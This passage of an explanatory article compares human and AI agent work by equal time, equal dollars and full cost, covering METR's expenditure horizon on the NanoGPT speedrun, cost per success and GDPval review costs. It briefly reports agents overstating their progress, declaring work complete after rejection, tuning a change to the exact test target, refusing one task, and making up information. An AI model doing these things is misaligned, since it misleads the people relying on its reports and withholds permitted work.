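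The agent could check its remaining time and money at any point, but it spent less than half of the model budget on either paper. On one, it planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. It declared one project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The six days included a 24-hour extension, which the researchers granted when both drafts fell short of the agent's standard.

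Kirgis and colleagues think agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work at a different pace. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but it seems to plan as though it couldn't. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it against others, such as a general tendency to declare work finished.

A second agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, had the opposite problem. The researchers gave it one of the two questions and the same limits, and their software restarted it with a new review whenever it stopped early. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It tried many ideas and began testing one at a larger scale only after it had spent most of the money. On the same question, the first agent spent about $1,200 over nearly the full six days, so the second spent money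 roughly seven times as fast.

For systems like these, "the same time" can only mean the same time limit. Whether that is fair depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Someone who hands a project to an agent and leaves gets whatever the agent has produced when it stops, so the decision to stop is part of its performance, as it would be for a person who stopped early. To find out what the model could achieve with the full time, the evaluator has to make it continue. According to the leaderboard for PostTrainBench, a test in which agents train small language models, someone manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early, so its score reflects both the agent and that prompting.

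Using the remaining time wouldn't necessarily have fixed the two papers. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same weaknesses. They tested only two research questions. The original authors had spent months on their papers, with far more compute for experiments, so the study doesn't compare the agents with people who had six days. It is still good evidence that these agents manage time badly.

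### When equal time is the right comparison

The strongest reason to hold time equal is a deadline. If a company has to restore a failed service by morning, a better repair delivered at noon is worth much less, and the price of a few million tokens hardly matters. Elapsed time is then the correct measure, even though it favours the agent, which can work all 144 hours of a six-day period while a person working eight hours a day works 48.

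Holding working hours equal removes an agent's advantage of being able to run around the clock. This suits comparisons of progress per hour of effort, like the one Starace and colleagues made, but it can't show who would finish first. Their participants had up to four weeks to record 48 hours of work, and an agent could have run for 672 hours in that time.

Equal time is also informative when experiments limit how fast the work can go. If each experiment takes a day and its result determines which one to run next, a person and an agent can each complete six experiments in six days, and generating tokens faster won't allow a seventh. If they also have the same equipment, the difference in their results mostly reflects how well they chose and interpreted their experiments.

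The agents in the *AutoDataBench* study faced a milder version of this limit. They had to write training tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for another model, and they could check the difficulty only by having that model attempt them. When Luo and colleagues gave the agent built on Kimi K3 180 minutes instead of 45, it used 139 minutes on average, and its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 out of 1. The researchers attribute the improvement to better control of difficulty. The two conditions also differed in some other ways, so the longer limit may not explain the whole gain.

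This argument weakens if one side can run experiments in parallel. If each test takes a day, an agent with 32 machines can test 32 variations in the time a person with one machine tests one. An equal-time comparison would then measure access to equipment as well as judgement, so the evaluator also has to equalise the compute available for experiments.

An equal-time comparison also partly measures spending if the developer can run extra copies of the agent, since paying for ten copies can buy a better result in the same time. This is acceptable for a real deadline, because a buyer would use the extra copies too. But the buyer could also hire several people, so a comparison with one person doesn't show that the agent would beat a human team. To compare a single agent with a single person, an evaluation has to fix the number of copies and report the serving speed along with the hours.

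## What does an equal-dollar comparison show?

An equal-dollar comparison shows whether a person or an AI system produces the better result for a given amount of money. It suits a buyer deciding which to pay for. It doesn't show which is faster, and its outcome can change when wages or token prices change, even if neither gets better at the task.

### Why METR counts in dollars

In its July 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, METR argued for comparing human and AI work in dollars, mainly because money is what an AI company allocates. A company that wants a faster training program can pay a researcher or run an agent, and it needs to know what the next thousand dollars would buy from each. Prices also let the evaluator add up costs that have no other common unit, such as an hour of a researcher's time, a million tokens and an hour on a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models.

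METR combines this with continuous scoring, which records how much each agent improved the program. The pass-or-fail scoring used for the time horizon gives an agent that just misses the target the same mark as one that achieves nothing. Continuous scoring gives more information per run, so an evaluator needs fewer runs to tell two models apart.

An evaluator can still convert the result back into hours, but METR finds this awkward when experiments make up much of the spending, because the cost of renting GPUs then appears as hours of human labour.

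The comparison also has to use the money that each side spent, which can be much less than its budget. Two of the research runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe used less than half of their model budget. Comparing the resulting papers with what a researcher could produce for the whole budget would understate the agent's value for money. METR reduced this problem in its own study by using software that prompted agents to continue until they had used a large allowance of tokens.

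### The expenditure horizon and the cost saving

With *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) as the agent's score after spending *x* dollars and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) as the person's, METR defines the expenditure horizon as

*X* = sup{*x* ≥ 0 : *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≥ *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*)}

"Sup" stands for supremum, the upper limit of a set, so the horizon is the largest equal budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person.

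METR also defines a cost saving. For each amount spent on the agent, the evaluator works out what a person would have cost for the same score, subtracts the agent's cost, and takes the largest difference:

Δ = max<sub>*x* ≥ 0</sub> {*s*<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*)) − *x*}

Here *s*<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup> is the person's score curve read in reverse, from a score to the cost of reaching it.

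In a hypothetical example, a person makes a program 1% faster for every $2,500 spent, so the percentage improvement from spending *x* dollars is *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = *x*/2,500. An agent's percentage improvement grows with the square root of the spending, *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) = √*x*/50. Doubling the improvement therefore takes four times the spending with the agent, but only twice the spending with the person.

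| Improvement | Person's cost | Agent's cost | Saved by using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $500 | $100 | $400 |
| 0.5% | $1,250 | $625 | $625 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $2,500 | $0 |
| 2% | $5,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |

The agent costs one-fifth as much as human labor for a 0.2% improvement and twice as much for a 2% improvement. Both cost $2,500 for a 1% improvement, so the expenditure horizon is $2,500. Spending *x* dollars on the agent saves 50√*x* − *x* dollars compared with paying for the same improvement in human labor. The saving is greatest when agent spending is $625, and it is also $625 at that point.

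Another dollar buys more improvement from the agent until $625 has been spent on it, and more from the person after that. The cheapest way to reach 2% is therefore to spend $625 on the agent and then $3,750 on the person, for a total of $4,375, compared with $5,000 for the person alone. This assumes that the person's rate of progress stays the same after the agent's improvements, as METR also assumes.

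The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a news report on the study, describes the horizon as the budget above which the human is cheaper. That is correct for a buyer who must give the whole job to either the agent or the human, but a buyer who can use both should switch from the agent to the human much earlier. Someone who kept paying the agent until the $2,500 horizon would spend $1,875 on the second 0.5 per cent, which the human could have produced for $1,250.

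The gap between the horizon and the saving depends on the shape of the agent's curve. Suppose another agent gains 1% for its first $100 and then stops improving. Its horizon is also $2,500, because a person needs that much to reach 1%, but its saving is $2,400. If the agent needed $2,400 to gain the same 1%, its horizon would still be $2,500, but its saving would be $100. For agents that level off, the horizon mostly reflects how much they can improve the program, while the saving also reflects how much they spend to do it.

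### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Every entry in the NanoGPT speedrun trains a model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs until its prediction error on a fixed set of unseen text falls to a target level. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

METR ran agents built on six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. Each agent had one main run, which started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. A 1% improvement on that record is less than a second. In each run, the agent could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and GPU time over five days, and it had continuous access to 32 GPUs for testing ideas in parallel.

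The starting record matters because the models' training data may describe later ones. METR first tried an older record, with a training time of about five minutes, and found that some agents reproduced improvements people had published after it. When METR asked the models about records after number 78, none showed any knowledge of them. But AI systems had already contributed to this more recent starting record, which probably left less for the agents to find.

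In most runs, experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since the agents had 32 GPUs available at all times and ran many experiments, while human contributors often tested their ideas on a single GPU. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent around $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records. METR left this spending out of its estimate of human costs, so the comparison makes people look somewhat cheaper than they were.

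The agents recorded more progress than they had made. Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by chance. METR therefore re-ran every solution recorded as progress, along with the three best from each $500 of spending, at least 40 times each. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their horizons were zero.

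The other four models made real improvements, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5, with about 1% and $2,300. METR equates gains of this size with one or two human contributions. At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human labour.

METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes they would accept in the real project. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped updating a large part of the network once the prediction error was within about 0.001 of the target. This saved time in the test but depended too closely on the exact target to be reliable.

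The human rate of progress comes from records that the project accepted, so it is fairer to count only the accepted share of the models' improvements. The accepted improvement is about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and about 0.5% for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 per 1%, their horizons would be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

Most of the acceptable changes were adjustments to settings, which the maintainer expected to be less useful for training other models. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data-loading code. The agent found this improvement by timing each step, and human contributors often make improvements of this kind.

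With only one main run per model, the $1,000 gap between the two best horizons could be due to chance. The margins of error on METR's curves cover noise in measuring each solution, but not variation between runs. The study gives better evidence that these agents made small improvements than that one was better value than another.

METR estimates the total human labour on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had minimal effect on it up to the time of the study. That conclusion may already be out of date. The Decoder points out that the study didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already available by the time of its report.

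### How the price of human progress changes the result

METR based its figure of $2,500 per 1% on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind each record. METR calls the figure highly uncertain, so it recalculated the two longest horizons with a lower and a higher price.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
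| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the price of human progress rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. GPT-5.5 is ahead at $1,000 per 1% and behind at the two higher prices, although METR says the order of the models stays roughly the same.

Dividing each horizon by the human price gives the improvement at which the curves cross. For GPT-5.5, the crossings are at 0.16%, 0.92% and 0.94%, so the agent gained almost nothing between $2,300 and $9,400 of spending. Its horizon grew about fourfold between the last two rows because the human price grew fourfold.

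If human progress costs $1,000 per 1%, the curves cross when both agents have spent less than $200 and improved the program by less than 0.2%. With so little spent, finding one useful idea slightly earlier or later can change which agent leads. The reversal between the two models is therefore weak evidence about their abilities, and the horizon can't rank them reliably at that price.

The $14,400 horizon has a different weakness. It exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so it must depend on an assumption about the agent's score after the run ended. Dividing $14,400 by the human price gives 1.44%, close to the agent's final result, which suggests that the calculation keeps the score constant from that point. If the agent would have kept improving, its horizon at that price would be longer.

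METR argues that errors in the human price affect the horizon more than the improvement at the crossing point. In the hypothetical example, doubling the person's price to $5,000 per 1% quadruples the horizon to $10,000 but only doubles the improvement at the crossing point, to 2%. An evaluator who is unsure of the human price can therefore estimate how much an agent achieves before people overtake it more reliably than the budget at which they overtake it.

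Flat curves also limit how much METR's wasteful use of GPUs affects the comparison. If an agent levels off at a 1% gain, a cheaper set-up gets it there for less money, but the person still catches up at $2,500. The agent's cost saving over the person would change more. An agent that reaches 1% after spending $2,000 saves $500, and one that reaches it after $1,000 saves $1,500.

### Why a second run doesn't double the gain

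An agent that beats a person when each has $1,000 may not produce twice the gain if it is run twice. In the hypothetical example, spending $625 on the agent improves the program by 0.5%, but spending $1,250 improves it by only 0.71%. The second $625 adds 0.21%, less than the 0.25% it would add if spent on the person.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this by treating possible improvements as apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly for the money. An agent picks more cheaply but can reach only the lower part of the tree. The share of apples left on the tree is

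λe<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − λ)e<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here λ is the share of apples the agent can reach, *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on the person and the agent, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds the apples it can reach. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only the person can pick.

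Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks those at a rate of 1 per $1,000, ten times the person's rate of 0.1.

| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $2,000 | 26% | 18% |
| $4,000 | 29% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The agent gains only seven percentage points from its second $1,000, because it has already picked most of the apples within its reach. The person overtakes the agent at about $3,400, which is the expenditure horizon in this version of the example.

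A buyer who can use both should pay the agent first and then switch to the person after spending

*x̄*<sub>A</sub> = (1/*r*<sub>A</sub>) · ln[λ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>H</sub>) / ((1 − λ)*r*<sub>H</sub>)]

With the numbers above, this comes to about $1,350. The formula applies only if λ*r*<sub>A</sub> is greater than *r*<sub>H</sub>, so that the agent picks more with its first dollar than the person does. Otherwise there is no reason to start with the agent.

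After the agent has spent $1,350, low apples make up only 10% of the apples left, down from 30%. A new run of the same agent from that point would only match the person on its first dollar and then fall behind. Its expenditure horizon would be zero, even though the model and prices hadn't changed. An expenditure horizon therefore describes an agent on a particular version of a problem, and two agents' horizons are directly comparable only if both agents start from the same version.

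Earlier human work doesn't shorten the horizon in this way. People in the model pick low and high apples at the same rate, so the mix stays the same and the agent can still pick 30% of what remains. Because of this prediction, METR prefers to start agents from a program that people have optimised heavily but other agents have not. Record 78 of the speedrun met the first condition better than the second.

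Cunningham and Shetty point to an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as evidence that agents find real but shallow improvements. Over about two days, Karpathy's agent tried around 700 changes to the training of a small language model. About 20 worked, and combining them gave an improvement of roughly 11%. Karpathy considered all of these improvements real, though not groundbreaking. The result fits their model, but it doesn't test the prediction about second runs. Testing that would require restarting the same agent from the improved program and measuring how much more it found.

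The two researchers also estimate, from what they call a loose reading of the evidence, that agents in March 2026 could contribute between a week and a month of professional work before stalling. Even a week of that work would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. Under METR's main estimate of human costs, none of its agents contributed that much on the speedrun, though the earlier AI contributions to record 78 may explain part of the shortfall.

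The model makes several simplifications that limit how far it applies. It treats the agent's reach as fixed, but a newer AI model or better software could reach more of the tree and produce another large gain. It assumes that human discoveries don't create new opportunities for agents, although Cunningham and Shetty expect that they do. It also leaves out the limited supply of compute for experiments, which accounted for most of the spending in METR's runs.

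### When the horizon isn't informative

The expenditure horizon works best when progress is gradual. Suppose a person makes no progress for the first $25,000 of spending, then finds a single improvement worth 10%. The average rate is still 1% per $2,500, but an agent that found a 0.1% improvement on its first day would stay ahead until the person's breakthrough and have a horizon of $25,000. On such problems, the result depends mostly on when a rare discovery happens, and an evaluator would need many human and agent attempts to estimate either curve.

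This problem is less severe for the speedrun. In the period that METR used for its estimate, no record cut the training time by more than 8%, and the average rate of progress was stable over any long stretch. The straight line in METR's comparison describes many people's work over more than a year. No single person's progress would look as smooth, because the contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

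The horizon is also unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. Suppose an agent finds a 0.1% improvement at no cost and then gains 1% for every $2,600, while the person gains 1% for every $2,500. The person catches up when each has spent $6,500. If the agent needs $2,550 per 1%, the person catches up at $12,750. A 2% error in the agent's cost would therefore nearly double its horizon, and real cost estimates are much less precise.

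If the agent is ahead at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon. Evidence suggests that this is already a practical concern. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models design machine learning experiments. Both proposed experiments for the same coding agent to run, and both had 40 hours on one H100 GPU. At least two experts attempted each task without AI assistance on the design, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

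Claude Opus 5.5 did better than this baseline on average. The researchers estimate that it used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. The comparison held GPU hours equal but not spending. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that raising the agent's spending to the human level could improve its results substantially.

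Given these averages, an evaluator can't assume that people will overtake an agent if the budget is large enough. However, the agent may not lead on every task or at every budget, and the model refused to attempt one of the eight tasks.

The cost of reaching a fixed score is still useful when an agent is always ahead. The evaluator divides the person's cost by the agent's:

*s*<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*s*) / *s*<sub>A</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*s*)

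In the hypothetical example, this ratio is 5 for an improvement of 0.2%, 1 for an improvement of 1%, and one half for an improvement of 2%. If the agent were cheaper for every improvement, the ratio would stay above 1 and still show how much cheaper the agent was. The ratio usually depends on the chosen score, so the score has to be reported with it.

An equal-dollar comparison of a person and an agent also leaves out the ways they can work together. METR expects that people who use AI well will achieve more for the same money than people or AI could alone, but notes that in some earlier research people did worse with AI than without it. Paying an agent for the first half per cent and a person for the rest is a simple division of labour that doesn't cover a researcher who uses AI throughout the day to write code, check ideas and analyse results.

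That second kind of work may matter more now. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation published in November 2026 that found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and much of that came from researchers using models as assistants. It also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

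An agent could have a short expenditure horizon and still save a company a lot of money. Measuring those savings would require an experiment that has similar researchers work on the same problem, some with AI and some without, and records the cost of both labour and computing. METR thinks such an experiment would be very informative but difficult to organise.

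## What belongs in the cost of AI work?

The full cost of AI work includes tokens, compute for tools and experiments, failed attempts, human checking and repair, and a share of the cost of setting up the agent. Published comparisons vary in how many of these costs they include, so the same model can look hundreds of times cheaper than a person in one calculation and barely cheaper in another.

### From a token bill to a finished job

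The hypothetical agent from earlier, which cuts a slow program's running time by 30%, reads 2 million tokens and writes 50,000. This costs $6 at full prices, while a programmer's four hours cost $600.

Most of the 2 million tokens are text that the agent has already read. With prompt caching, providers can store the results of processing this text and charge less when the model reads it again. If the cache covers 1.8 million tokens at a tenth of the normal price, input costs 95 cents instead of $5. The agent also needs a machine to run the program, which adds 5 cents for 20 minutes at 15 cents an hour.

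If half of all attempts fail and automatic tests show which ones, the agent needs two attempts on average. A programmer then spends half an hour reviewing the version that passed, at $150 an hour. In one case in five, the programmer finds a flaw that the tests missed and spends an hour fixing it. The employer also spent $20,000 connecting the agent to the company's code and writing its instructions, and will use the agent for 1,000 tasks.

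| Item | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens at full price | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Output tokens | $1.00 | $6.00 |
| Discount for cached input | −$4.05 | $1.95 |
| Machine for running the program | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Failed attempts | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Review | $75.00 | $79.00 |
| Repairs | $30.00 | $109.00 |
| Share of set-up | $20.00 | $129.00 |

The agent now costs about a fifth as much as the programmer, instead of a hundredth. Review and repair make up more than 80% of the total, so halving token prices would save only about $2. Two attempts take 40 minutes, the review takes 30 and repairs take 12 on average, for a total of 82 minutes. The agent therefore delivers a finished job about three times as fast as the programmer, down from twelve times as fast on a single run.

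The breakdown of costs differs for other kinds of work. Experiments made up most of the cost in METR's NanoGPT runs, and a task that a program can check completely may need no human review. The set-up share depends on how often the employer uses the agent. Set-up would cost $200 per task if spread over 100 tasks, but for a single task the programmer would be far cheaper than the agent.

An evaluator shouldn't add the cost of training the model to the token price. The provider has to recover that cost through its prices, much as a programmer's wage partly pays for earlier education.

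### Prices, discounts and dates

The price a customer pays for a token can differ from what the token costs the provider. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026) adds up a provider's spending on hardware, energy, networking, operations, security and failed requests, plus a return on capital. It then divides the total by the number of successful requests. The researchers work for XDC Network, which is promoting its own inference system, and their figures are hypothetical.

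In their example, a data centre has fixed costs of $6,000 a month, and each request adds $0.0004. Each request costs the provider 0.64 cents on average if customers send a million a month, but only 0.1 cents if they send ten million. The provider's cost per request depends heavily on how busy its hardware is, even if its prices stay the same.

A company that buys access to a model should count the price it pays. An AI developer that uses its own model for research pays to run it and may also give up revenue, because the same chips could have served customers.

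Customers may also pay less than the list price. Some providers charge less for cached input or at off-peak times, and a subscription replaces the price per token with a flat fee up to a usage limit. Someone who pays $200 a month for an agent pays $10 per task if they give it 20 tasks that month, and 50 cents per task if they give it 400. An evaluator can use either the list price or a share of the subscription fee, but has to state which.

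A dollar figure also needs a date, because providers change their prices and replace their models. For instance, Adamczewski and Bloom used an older model's prices, which roughly halved the apparent cost of GPT-6 Astra's work on the Erdős problems.

Using one published tariff for every run avoids some of these problems. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?*, tested three AI research systems, each made up of several agents. They compared each system's usual workflow with versions in which the agents could exchange messages, choose which agent worked next and check each other's output. All three systems used the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, and the researchers estimated the cost of each run as

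(1.32 · *T*<sub>in</sub> + 3.96 · *T*<sub>out</sub>) / 10<sup>6</sup> dollars

Here *T*<sub>in</sub> and *T*<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of input and output tokens, and the rates are DeepSeek's peak prices per million tokens on 23 September 2026. With its usual workflow, the ARK system read an average of 48.85 million tokens and wrote 1.22 million per task, at an estimated cost of $69.31.

Using the same token prices throughout makes differences in token use easier to see. For EvoScientist, the full set of changes raised the average cost from $15.44 to $51.50, while the average score stayed at about 16 out of 100. Because prices were the same, the increase came entirely from extra tokens. The paper also gives the token counts, so readers can recalculate the costs at other prices. But Liu and colleagues ran each task only once per version, so the scores are less certain than the cost calculations.

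The estimates are calculated costs, not amounts anyone paid, and they include no discount for caching. Input accounts for 93% of ARK's estimated cost of $69.31. If the provider had charged a tenth of the normal price for nine-tenths of that input, the total would have been about $17. Without a caching discount, a system's estimated cost also doesn't reflect how efficiently it reuses text.

In preliminary experiments for TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change to the software around the model so that it used prompt caching better. The cost of the model that designed the experiments fell to about a fifth, with no change in measured performance.

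The cost of a whole run would fall by less. Claude Opus 5.5's runs cost $282 on average, including GPU time at $2.50 an hour and the other models used in each run. A run that used its full 40 GPU-hours would cost $100 in GPU time alone, however well the software used the cache.

The division of work among agents also affected the cost. When Claude Opus 4.8 designed the experiments and separate agents carried them out and monitored the process, a run cost $190 in model use. A run cost $101 when a single agent did everything, and Jaffe and Sherburn found no clear difference in performance. The cost measured with one set-up is therefore weak evidence of the least the same work could cost with that model.

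### Cost per success

An agent that costs $1 per attempt isn't necessarily cheaper than one that costs $3, because it may fail more often. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, combine price and reliability in the expected cost of one correct solution. Suppose each attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *p*. If *N* is the expected number of attempts until the first success, then

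*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*

The user always makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − *p*, is back at the start. Solving for *N* gives 1/*p*, so the cost per success is

*v* = *C* / *p*

At $2 per attempt and a 50% success rate, each success costs $4 on average. If the agent can never solve the task, the cost is infinite. *C* has to be the average cost of all attempts, because failures also cost money and may run until they reach the budget limit.

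The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An agent that misreads the instructions in the same way every time gains nothing from trying again. Kakkad and colleagues similarly point out that an overloaded server or a software defect can affect many attempts at once.

Evaluators also need to apply the formula to each task separately. Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. Using its average success rate of 50% gives a cost of $4 per success, but the actual costs are $2.22 and $20, an average of $11.11. If the agent could never solve a task, no number of attempts would be enough, even if its average success rate across tasks were high.

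The other assumption is that someone can recognise a success. Erol and colleagues used questions with known answers, but a user with a new problem needs a test or a reviewer. If reviewing each attempt costs *K*, the cost per success becomes (*C* + *K*)/*p*. In the invented programming task, the programmer reviewed only one version because there were automatic tests. Without them, the programmer would have to review every attempt, raising the cost before repairs from $79 to $154.

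Ranking models by cost per correct answer can reverse a ranking based on token prices. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, assigning each problem to either the model or a human expert, whichever was cheaper. On a difficult school mathematics competition, the average cost per correct answer was $14.67 with GPT-4o mini and $2.03 with o3-mini, which cost more per token but reasoned better. On two-digit addition, where both models were accurate, o3-mini cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

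Taking a majority vote among three or four answers didn't lower the cost per correct answer on any of the six datasets. Three votes triple the cost of an attempt, so they reduce this cost only if they more than triple the chance of success, which is impossible when a single answer is right more than a third of the time. But voting is most useful when nobody can tell which answer is correct, and a measure that assumes correct answers can be recognized for free leaves out that benefit.

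### Review and rework in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how review changes the result. It is an OpenAI benchmark based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compared documents, spreadsheets and other files produced by models with those produced by human professionals, without being told which were which.

The cost analysis covers 220 tasks. A professional needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's work took an expert 109 minutes, worth $86. The researchers calculated savings in three ways, using *H* for the human time or cost, *M* for the model's, *R* for the review's, and *w* for the share of comparisons the model won, not counting ties.

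- The bare ratio is *H*/*M*, which assumes that someone uses the model's work without checking it.
- With one try, an expert reviews the model's work and does the whole task again if it isn't good enough. The expected time or cost is *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.
- With up to *n* tries, the expert asks the model again after each failure and does the task only if all *n* fail. The expected time or cost is (*M* + *R*)(1 − (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>)/*w* + (1 − *w*)<sup>*n*</sup>*H*.

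As *n* grows, the last expression approaches (*M* + *R*)/*w*, the cost per success when every attempt includes a review. The columns for repeated tries use this limit. Each ratio divides the person's time or cost by that of the alternative, so a value below 1 means using the model is slower or more expensive.

| Model | Win rate | Speed: bare | Speed: one try | Speed: repeated tries | Cost: bare | Cost: one try | Cost: repeated tries |
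|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

The bare ratios imply that GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents per task. But an expert then spends 109 minutes checking the output, and 61% of the time a professional has to redo the task, which takes 404 minutes. With one try, the expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the professional alone. GPT-4o has the best bare ratios, but it takes more time and money than the professional alone once an expert has to check its work.

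Trying the model first saves time or money only if *w* is greater than (*M* + *R*)/*H*. For GPT-5, that threshold is about 28% for time and 24% for cost, and almost all of it comes from the review.

The savings depend heavily on what counts as good enough, because a model's work could lose to an experienced professional's and still be usable. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often rated the work acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts had to redo only that share of the 61% of cases that GPT-5 didn't win, trying GPT-5 once first would make the work about 2.2 times as fast, instead of 1.12 times.

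Patwardhan and colleagues also expect repeated tries to work better in practice than in their formula, because an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next version faster. They leave out the time needed to review a human's work, which further understates the savings.

Other simplifications favour the models. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses were "catastrophic", for example because the work was dangerously wrong, and the calculation leaves out the damage such mistakes could cause. The published ratios also match a calculation from overall averages, which understates the time people spend redoing work because models win less often on longer tasks. If a model wins 60% of two-hour tasks and 20% of twelve-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each, the averages give 4.2 hours of rework per task, but the true figure is 5.2.

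The four models in the table are now old, and the study gives no costs for Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer at the time. Under the formulas, repeated tries with a model that had GPT-5's speed and price but an 80% win rate would cost 3.3 times less than a professional. Even a 100% win rate would raise the saving only to 4.2 times, because an expert would still have to review everything.

A newer model's price would matter much less. If the model cost ten times as much as GPT-5, the ratio at an 80% win rate would fall only from 3.3 to 3.1. At GPT-5's price, halving the review cost would double the ratio to 6.6. Work that is easier to check could therefore save much more money than cheaper tokens.

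### Savings based on assumed oversight

Comparisons still often report time and cost as simple ratios. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that agents worked 88.3–96.6% faster than an average human worker and cost 90.4–96.2% less. It also found that their work was worse and that they sometimes made up information or misused tools. Having to find and correct made-up information would reduce an employer's savings.

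Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, include some human time on the AI side of their comparison. They compare two products from the AI company Perplexity: Search, which answers questions, and Computer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. They estimate that a task takes an average of 269 minutes for a person who has only Search and 36 minutes with Computer, which also cuts the cost by 94%.

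The study uses Perplexity's own product data, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. The researchers also estimated how long people would take instead of measuring it. Yang, in an article also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, explains that they started with 10,000 pairs of sessions in which the same user gave both products nearly identical first requests. They then listed Computer's actions, apart from searching, and estimated how long an experienced person would need for each. They used official wage data to convert those times into costs.

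This method makes the human estimate depend on the agent's behaviour. If Computer takes unnecessary steps, the estimate may include time for a person to do them too. The researchers checked the result by using a language model to estimate the human time, which gave similar savings. They also interviewed 25 users, who described their previous methods as 5 to 300 times slower. Neither check timed people doing the tasks.

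The 36 minutes consist of 26 minutes of work by Computer and an assumed 10 minutes of human oversight. Yang reports that the average cost advantage would disappear only if oversight took 260 minutes, or about 120 minutes in the kind of work where the advantage is smallest. A different assumption about oversight therefore probably wouldn't reverse the result, but it could change its size. If oversight took the 109 minutes that experts spent reviewing work in GDPval, the total would be 135 minutes, and Computer would be twice as fast as the person with Search instead of more than seven times as fast.

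GDPval's tasks are different, and some of Perplexity's users may need only a quick look at the output. But the study measures quality by whether users' next messages sound dissatisfied, which misses errors they didn't notice. Dissatisfaction was 55% lower with Computer than with Search. Yang describes the savings as approximate orders of magnitude and notes that the users were early adopters. A more precise figure would require timing people on the same tasks, including the time they spend checking and correcting the agent's work.

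## What belongs in the cost of human work?

The cost of human work raises the same questions about failed attempts, preparation and prices as the cost of an agent. Counting all of these, the average cost of one successful result is

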